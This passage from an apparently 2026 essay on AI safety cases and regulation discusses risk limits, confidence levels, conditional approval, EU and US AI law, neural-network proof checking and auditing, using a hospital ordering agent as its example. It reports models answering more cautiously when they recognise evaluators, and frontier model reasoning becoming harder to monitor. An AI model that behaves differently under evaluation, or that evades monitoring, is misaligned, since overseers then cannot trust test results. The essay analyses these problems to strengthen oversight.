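But regulators do not apply the one-in-a-billion limit to software directly. Engineers use records of similar parts to calculate how often pumps and wires fail, but they assign no failure rate to the code. The software must instead meet a graded list of development and verification objectives. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing software against the limit would take far too long. Meeting all the objectives shows that the developer worked carefully, but not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

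The main objection to fixed limits for AI is that if nobody can test whether a system meets the limit, a developer can only reach the required number through assumptions, such as multiplying the error rates of two components as if they were independent. A limit is useful when tests or proofs can show that a system meets it. The hospital's limit of 1 in 100,000 is just barely verifiable if a proof covers most of the requests, but a limit of one in a billion would not be.

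It also matters whether the limit applies per request, per ward or across all wards. At a rate of one harmful order per 100,000 requests, a ward with 100 requests a day would have one about every 2.7 years, while a thousand such wards would have 365 a year in total. A regulator who approves the agent for one ward has not decided that 365 harmful orders a year would be tolerable.

### As low, and as confident, as reasonably practicable

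In Britain, by contrast, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted this phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive added guideline limits on a person's yearly risk of death:

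- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable.
- Between these limits, the risk is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

These figures come from industrial safety, and a hospital regulator could choose others, but they are a useful check on the hospital's own limit. Suppose 1 harmful order in 50 kills the patient. Someone who has 30 requests in a year then has a yearly risk of

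30 × 1/100,000 × 1/50 = 6 in a million

which is in the middle band. A long-stay patient with 1,000 requests has a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the upper limit for the public. A limit per request can therefore be too loose for the sickest patients.

The advantage of the British rule is that the duty to reduce risk continues after the system meets the limit. Suppose the hospital's rate is already 0.9 in 100,000, and a few hours of programming would make the gate refuse a second identical order within an hour. The British rule requires the hospital to make that change, while a fixed limit would let it ignore the problem.

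Safety engineers have proposed a parallel rule for confidence, that a developer should be "as confident as reasonably practicable". The zero-failure rule shows how this could be applied. Each batch of 69,315 clean tests takes 693 GPU-hours and halves the risk of wrongly approving a system at the limit. The first batch lowers that risk from 100 to 50 per cent, the fifth from about 6 to 3 per cent, and the tenth from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. Each batch takes the same computing time, so at some point that time is far out of proportion to the doubt another batch removes.

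Both rules depend on cost estimates that the developer usually supplies and has a reason to inflate. Regulators in older industries can compare such estimates with established good practice, but frontier AI has little of it. The rule has a worse flaw when applied to confidence, because a developer could run every practicable check and still know almost nothing about whether its model is dangerous. The British limits on risk include a level above which cost does not normally excuse the risk. A rule about confidence needs an equivalent minimum, below which the regulator refuses approval however hard the developer tried.

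### A judged argument without a number

A regulator can also read the whole safety case and decide whether it is convincing, without setting a numerical limit. Feakins and colleagues quote a UK Ministry of Defence definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use and environment. They criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments for AI into hard standards, which they consider rigid. They argue that safety cases work because they fit a particular system and change with it.

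A reviewer using judgement can consider doubts that no failure rate includes. They might notice that the ward's night staff would be unlikely to spot a wrong medicine, or that the specification ignores patients who arrive without records. A hospital that concentrates on meeting a target failure rate may never look for these problems.

Two competent reviewers can reach opposite conclusions, and without an agreed standard neither can show that the other is wrong. Developers also make many choices that affect the conclusion before the regulator sees the case. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of what its model GPT-6 Astra can do. The model refuses some dangerous requests, so whether it could have carried them out is unclear. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which made it more likely to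 overestimate the danger than to underestimate it.

Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. Its score is 50 per cent if refusals count as successes, 37.5 per cent if the developer leaves them out, and 30 per cent if they count as failures. If the developer requires extra safeguards above 40 per cent, the model needs them only when refusals count as successes.

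Martino Lena calls such decisions value choices that look technical, and proposes that the European Union's AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make them. For each point, a developer would record its decision and the principle behind it. A regulator could then see when a developer's choices differ from everyone else's, but would still have to decide which safety cases to accept.

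### Conditional approval

A regulator can approve a system for a fixed period and a narrow use while the developer collects more evidence, rather than fully approving or rejecting it. The European Union already does this for some medicines. A conditional authorisation lasts one year and can be renewed, and the company must complete agreed studies. For AI, this brings the benefits sooner and provides evidence from real use, so nobody has to argue that the test requests resemble those from the ward.

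Monitoring measures common failures well but can easily miss rare ones. On a ward with 100 requests a day, a 90-day approval covers 9,000 requests. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the hospital's limit, has a 41 per cent chance of producing no harmful orders in that time. The regulator should therefore also require the hospital to track more frequent events, such as how often a pharmacist corrects a draft.

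The main objection is that approval is hard to withdraw. After a year the ward may have reassigned the staff who used to place the orders, and stopping the agent could then endanger patients too. The regulator also needs the power to act, because a condition protects people only if someone can enforce it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee any action when AISI's assessment differs from a company's.

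### What AI law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The code's chapter on severe risks, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), always covers four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

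For each of these risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers and why they ensure that the risk is acceptable. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The estimates behind this judgement need not be numbers, so a developer may rate a risk as "moderate" or describe it as unlikely with a high impact.

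The developer also has to include a safety margin, which should allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose the next tier begins at 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and a model completes 40 out of 100. Allowing for chance alone, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is just under 50 per cent. If its score was still rising by 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, an attacker who used ten times as many might raise that bound to nearly 60 per cent. Better tools could then push the model into the next tier. The Code lets the developer choose the confidence level, and a developer that chose 50 per cent could leave out most of the allowance for chance and report a comfortable margin.

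The rules on resources are more specific. Evaluators must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. They must also have enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This is the closest the Code comes to prescribing an amount of testing. But the period includes time for designing and debugging the tests, and if the tests are weak, running them for 20 days would still produce little evidence.

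Developers normally have to bring in independent evaluators. If they search early and find none with the right qualifications, they must account for the added uncertainty. Before release, they report why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that conclusion, much as a safety case lists its defeaters. They have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless, for example, the model has not changed.

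CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers this minimum standard far stricter than existing industry practice. The experts who led the drafting wanted it to develop further. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena notes that developers still have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification, and that regulators can't see some choices, including the decision to stop testing.

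California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), relies even more on disclosure. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains, companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, and government bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law attaches no probability to those words. Large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

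The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. *Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons committee published on November 18, 2026, lists ten gaps. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. According to the report, Britain also lacks independent checks on safety claims, safety evidence before release, and powers to restrict or stop a deployment. The committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules for known risks. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government had already proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

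Neither the European Code nor SB 53 sets a confidence level or a rule for when to stop testing. Two developers with identical results could reach opposite conclusions about the same tier, one using 50 per cent confidence and the other 99.9 per cent, and both would comply. The AI Office could reduce this problem without fixing a universal standard by asking every developer to state the confidence level behind each safety margin and to write down, before testing begins, how many tests it will run and what result would make it stop.

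### Which doubts are easier to accept

A regulator can have very different doubts about two systems with the same confidence bound. A doubt is easier to accept if it has been measured, if the possible harm is limited, if the decision is reversible, and if new evidence will soon reduce the doubt.

Measurement helps because a regulator can compare a measured doubt with a limit. For example, a 95 per cent confidence bound has a 5 per cent risk of error, which the regulator can compare with the risk it is willing to accept. It cannot do the same for the doubt about whether the tests included enough handwritten notes until somebody counts how many of the ward's requests are handwritten. The risk in favouring measured doubts is that people discuss the 5 per cent and forget the handwriting. When a doubt has not been measured, the regulator should ask for a measurement or restrict the use of the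 system, rather than treat the doubt as zero.

A regulator has reason to consider how much harm could occur in a single year as well as the average. Suppose leaving one doubt unresolved would add one harmful order every year, while leaving another unresolved would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of adding 1,000. The average is the same, but a hospital can find and correct an occasional error. A thousand in one year might come from a faulty update that reaches every ward at once and overwhelms the staff who would normally catch mistakes. A regulator therefore has good reason to prefer leaving the first doubt unresolved, or to have the supplier update a few wards at a time.

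Withdrawing a system reduces only the harm still to come. The hospital can switch its agent off in a minute, but that will not bring back a patient who has died. The ability to withdraw a system is therefore most valuable when the first signs of trouble appear before serious injuries do.

A promise to reduce uncertainty soon needs a date, a measurement and someone with the authority to act on the result. Keeping that promise can also conflict with limiting harm, because the quickest way to learn about a system is to use it widely. If a ward gets 10 emails and notes a day, it would take more than eight years to observe another 29,956. Fifty such wards would take 60 days, but they would expose fifty times as many patients each day.

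### The ordering agent

Suppose the hospital has proved that its form program works as specified, and the agent has passed 29,956 tests on emails and notes. The regulator still has four doubts.

| Doubt | Measured? | What limits the harm | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes too many harmful orders from emails and notes. | Yes: below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence | The gate caps the dose, but a wrong medicine can get through. | Supervised use on many wards |
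| The proof about forms does not apply. | No: the hospital's estimate is 1% | Very little, since forms make up 90% of requests | Tests on forms and a second pharmacist's review |
| The tests included too few handwritten notes. | No | The gate, as for other notes | Four staff hours of counting |
| The supplier replaces the language model. | No | The gate, for doses only | A new series of tests |

The regulator shouldn't accept any doubt about handwriting, because the hospital can settle it in an afternoon. The regulator can make approval end when the supplier changes the language model. For the forms, it can require the 2,995 tests that guard against a flawed proof, and specify that it will suspend the form program after one harmful order from a form.

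A regulator could grant conditional approval despite the remaining doubt about emails and notes. A pharmacist could approve every order the agent drafts from an email or a note on fifty wards for 60 days. At two minutes per order, that would take about 1,000 hours. The 29,956 clean tests put the failure rate below 2.3 in 10,000 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Even at that rate, the agent would draft about seven harmful orders during the trial. If the pharmacists missed one in ten of these, fewer than one would be expected to reach a patient.

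If the pharmacists found no harmful order, the hospital could combine the trial with the earlier tests. Its confidence that the rate of harmful orders is below 1 in 10,000 would then rise from 95 to 99.75 per cent. The trial would have to run about a week longer to make up for the errors that pharmacists miss.

Confidence of 95 per cent is enough to begin supervised use, because a person checks each order and the evidence will double within about two months. It is not enough for unsupervised use on a thousand wards, where the agent would handle 3.65 million emails and notes a year. Even if exactly 1 in 10,000 of these led to a harmful order, the agent would make 365 harmful orders a year. The regulator could end supervision on a few wards first, and set an expiry date and a maximum number of requests.

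### Releasing a frontier model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that the frontier model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. There is therefore little doubt about the model's ability, and a regulator faces the harder question of how reliable the safeguards are.

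A failure rate is less useful to the regulator for a frontier model than for the hospital's ordering agent, because attackers, unlike nurses, choose requests to make the system fail and can try again. Suppose the safeguards fail at random on 1 dangerous request in 100,000. An attacker who automates 69,315 attempts has an even chance of getting through, and a single success may produce a method that works every time. The regulator should therefore define the limit by how much effort an attacker can make, such as a team of ten experts working for a month, and should count blocked accounts and rate limits as part of the system.

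The possible harm has no clear upper limit, because one working attack can spread to many targets. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can close accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, though it can't recall an attack that somebody has already written. Once the developer publishes the weights, others can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and no regulator can retrieve the copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. A regulator should demand much more confidence before a developer publishes weights than before it offers access through its own service, even if the test results are identical.

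Later evidence also may not reduce the doubt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. But Martino Lena reports that, according to the company's own documentation for Astra, monitoring the model's reasoning became harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, relied mainly on its alignment, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Conditional approval depends on monitoring, so this weakness counts against a release more heavily than a wide confidence bound on one test would. More tests can narrow the bound, but months of use provide little reassurance if the monitor misses the relevant behaviour.

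The remaining uncertainty could also grow before an approval expires. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of a letter from AISI that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to questioners in Parliament on November 30, 2026. AISI wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models, that this appears to be speeding up development, and that how far it will go is "highly uncertain". New tools or a larger compute budget can make an approved model more dangerous within months. Approvals should therefore expire before the next expected jump in ability, and any major change to the model or its tools should trigger a new assessment.

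On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably accept a model like Astra running on the developer's own servers, with its strongest cyber abilities available at first only to a small group of vetted users. The European Code names staged access as a possible safeguard. Before widening access, the developer should have to show that its monitor detects a stated share of deliberately planted attacks, including kinds the monitor's designers had not seen. If the monitor falls below that share, access should automatically return to the smaller group. A regulator that cannot legally enforce this return should not count it as a reason for approval.

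## Auditing with less compute than the developer had

Suppose the regulator sends an auditor with 10 GPU-hours to review a safety case on which the hospital used 1,000. How much the auditor can confirm depends on the kind of check. If the hospital reports that its small network fails to flag a particular overdose, the auditor can confirm this by running the network once on that input. If the hospital reports a proof, a small program can check it, provided the verifier recorded its steps. But a passed test leaves only a log entry, so the auditor must either rerun the test, which takes 36 seconds, or trust the hospital.

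The hospital's verifier proved 900 of its 1,000 queries about the network, refuted 40 and abandoned 60. Running the network on all 40 counterexamples takes less than a second. The auditor should also spend a few seconds searching for counterexamples to the 60 abandoned queries, because a hospital that wanted to hide a failure could report it as a timeout. After that, only the 900 proofs remain to be checked.

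### How a verifier records a proof

A false property can always be disproved with short evidence, an input on which it fails. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that a method for giving equally short evidence for every true property would prove that NP = coNP, which is a major open question in computer science. Proofs that a property is true can therefore be very long.

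A branch-and-bound verifier can still record a proof as it works, because its tree of splits provides the structure. Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and the claim that y is at most 1.5. The verifier splits on the sign of x, so the record has two entries, one for x ≥ 0 and one for x ≤ 0. The checking program confirms that the two entries cover every possible x and that neither part contains a counterexample. Where x ≥ 0, the second neuron returns zero, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

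y = x, x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5

Together these give 1.5 < 1, which is impossible. In a larger network, the verifier finds a number to multiply each constraint by, so that the results add up to a similar contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such numbers exist whenever the constraints contradict one another. The checker only has to multiply and add.

The verifier Marabou stores these numbers in its record. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) uses a shorter record that lists only the splits. Its checker then uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to confirm that each part contains no counterexample. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN, but anyone who relies on it also has to trust Gurobi.

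### What the records cost

Duong and colleagues tested their method on 400 true properties of 16 networks, the largest with 1.7 million parameters. They proved and checked 363 properties within 1,000 seconds each using the verifier NeuralSAT, compared with 70 using Marabou and its own checker. Most proof records had fewer than 2,000 parts, but the longest had more than 10,000. On 54 problems that Marabou could verify, they report that the slowest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 seconds with Marabou's.

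*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens Marabou's records. A verifier derives many intermediate bounds that are never used in the final contradiction. The method works backwards from each finished part of the tree and drops the bounds that aren't needed for the contradiction. For example, if any negative total is a contradiction and the constraints add up to −2, the method can drop a bound whose removal raises the total to −1. The table gives averages per query.

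| Networks | Steps in full record | Steps after trimming | Time to verify | Time to check full record | Time to check trimmed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 s | 66 s | 8 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87 s | 14 s | 3 s |
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 15 s | 6 s | 1 s |
| Image classifier (CORA) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 s | 1,633 s | 266 s |

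For the image classifier, checking the full record took longer than the original verification. Trimming cut the checking time by more than four-fifths in all four rows and added 2 to 24 per cent to the verifier's running time. If the hospital's network resembles ACAS Xu, the auditor could check all 900 trimmed proofs in about two hours on one processor, compared with about 17 hours for the full records.

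The developer bears most of the computational burden. While recording full proofs for ACAS Xu, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries. The simplest form of trimming eliminated the memory failures, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that verifiers also have to switch off some of their optimisations to record a proof. An auditor who wants records should therefore ask for them before the developer starts. Duong and colleagues suggest using fast settings during development, then switching to settings that suit proof recording once every property holds.

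The checker can have bugs too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs and proved it correct in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proofs about them. It uses exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can't affect its results. But it took about 25 seconds to check proofs that Marabou had found in about 5.5 seconds, while Marabou's unverified checker needed at most 0.03 seconds on average. An auditor short of compute could run the fast checker on every proof and the verified checker on the most important ones.

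In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found errors in three existing proof checkers that could make them accept a false proof. His own project, in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, uses two separately written checkers for most kinds of record. Even a verified checker can misreport its results. In one trial, Philipp's team swapped the commands that end the program, and the altered checker still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

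Competitions for programs that solve logic puzzles such as 3-SAT already require this kind of evidence. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires every entrant in the main track to write a proof when it reports that a puzzle has no solution. The neural network competition requires evidence only for counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues list compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal. The tools are not ready for every network. Duong and colleagues' checker supports only ReLU networks of two common types, and Marabou does not yet produce proofs for functions it has to approximate with straight lines, such as softmax.

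### Spot checks

An auditor who can't repeat every test can repeat a random sample and apply the zero-failure rule to the hospital's records. If 1 per cent of the reported verdicts are wrong, the chance that 299 random reruns all agree with the report is

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

So 299 reruns without a discrepancy show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of the reported verdicts are wrong. The number of reruns needed is the same whether the hospital reported 30,000 tests or 30 million. A short list needs slightly fewer, such as 258 for a list of 1,000. The 299 reruns take 3 GPU-hours, compared with the 300 GPU-hours that the hospital used on emails and notes.

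This confirms that the hospital kept accurate records, but it can't confirm a very low failure rate. The hospital's claim depends on there being no failures in 29,956 tests, and one per cent of those is about 300. If the hospital had recorded a single harmful order as a pass, the auditor would have to rerun 95 per cent of the tests to have a 95 per cent chance of including that test.

Rereading stored records takes less compute than rerunning the requests. If the hospital stored every request and the resulting order, a second judge can check all 29,956 records without using the language model again. This would reveal orders that the original judge wrongly accepted, but not fabricated records. Rereading every record and rerunning 299 of the requests covers both problems reasonably well.

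A rerun may not match even an honest record, because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. The hospital can reduce such mismatches by storing the software settings and the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. If the rerun produces a harmful order, the auditor has found a real failure, whether or not the hospital's record was honest.

Spot checks miss selective reporting altogether, which puts the auditor at a greater disadvantage as the developer's compute budget grows. Suppose the true failure rate on emails and notes is 1 in 10,000, so a series of 29,956 tests has a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. The hospital could run three such series with its 1,000 GPU-hours, giving it a 14 per cent chance of at least one with no failures. A developer with 6,000 GPU-hours could run twenty, for a 64 per cent chance. If it reported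 only the series with no failures, all 299 reruns could match, because those passes really happened.

To prevent this, the auditor needs the full list of planned tests before the first one runs, and should draw the sample from that list. Any test without a result then counts as a failure until the hospital explains it.

### What to fix before testing begins

The list of tests is one of several choices that a developer could otherwise adjust after seeing the results.

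| Decision | What the hospital could commit to | What it could do without a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A definition of a harmful order, and a named judge | Decide that a bad order was acceptable after all |
| Test distribution | Random requests from every ward over the past year | Leave out the wards with the most handwriting |
| Stopping rule | 29,956 tests with no failures, or a betting rule that allows stopping at any time | Keep testing until the result looks good |
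| Compute limit | 600 seconds per verifier query, on stated hardware | Allow more time only where a proof seems close |
| Timeouts | Count as unproved and stay in the total | Drop them and report a higher share of proofs |

The plan should also set a minimum number of tokens for tests of dangerous abilities, so that a developer can't make a model look harmless by cutting off its attempts early.

The neural network competition shows how such a plan works in practice. The organisers finalised the 2026 rules in May, received the tools by mid-July and ran all of them themselves. They have also published their evaluation platform, so others can repeat the process. Some tools submitted counterexamples whose stated outputs were missing or differed from what the reference software computed. Ladner and colleagues admit that the rules were ambiguous about these cases, and the organisers decided to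 recompute the outputs from the inputs and ignore the stated values. A plan for a safety case should name someone other than the developer to make such decisions.

Philipp's project enforces its commitments with software that blocks AI agents from editing a specification once reviewers approve it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem with evidence. The hospital could follow the same rule, with the auditor approving any change and keeping both versions. Philipp notes that a frozen specification can still be wrong.

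### What outside evaluators get

Evaluators of frontier models have usually had less to work with than the hospital's auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reports that most outside assessments relied on public information and products. When evaluators did see confidential material, developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests come too late to prevent harm that a model causes while only the developer's staff are using it.

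In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving such access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less access than OpenAI had promised.

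Documents alone may not help auditors much. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. But he also worries that evaluators who share an office with staff will find it harder to criticise them. Anthropic reserves the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details from published findings, though not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons was behind a removal.

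The time available varies widely. The European Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Its seven design questions include duration, timing and disclosure, but compute is not a separate question.

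The developer and evaluator should agree on compute separately because spot checks of frontier models can use a lot of it. If each attempt at a hacking task is allowed 50 million tokens, 299 reruns could take about 15 billion. An evaluator with less compute could read the stored transcripts of many attempts and rerun only the few in which the model came closest to success.

All of this depends on the developers' cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that the UK's AISI would not be able to test either company's new models. AISI did later test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, but a safety case can't rely on an outside check that the developer is free to refuse.

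### Matching the audited system to the deployed one

If the hospital runs the language model on its own computers, the auditor can calculate a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing it with the hash of the file on the ward's computer would reveal a substitution. The auditor also needs hashes of the instructions, the gate's rules and the software that runs the model, since a change to any of them can change the orders. Even careful projects have not finished this step. Philipp's system, for example, lists everything a user still has to trust, but no outside party yet signs that list and ties it to the exact program file.

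When a supplier runs the model on its own servers, the hospital sees only the answers. The auditor can compare the live service with the audited copy by sending both the same 299 random requests, with the same settings and random sampling turned off. If every answer matches, the two systems probably differ on fewer than 1 per cent of requests. A change that affects 1 request in 10,000 would almost certainly go unnoticed. Small rounding differences between computers can also cause mismatches even when the models are identical.

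The same model may also treat an auditor differently from a nurse, and comparing hashes would not detect this because the model itself is unchanged. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models identical tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously and to reason at greater length. Some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

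The auditor can avoid this problem by sampling orders that the agent has already drafted for real nurses and having a pharmacist judge them. Chiodo favours observing models when they do not suspect an audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of past use does not help anyone anticipate new problems. The auditor therefore has to divide even a small budget between real orders, which show how the agent behaves now, and invented requests for situations the ward has not yet met.
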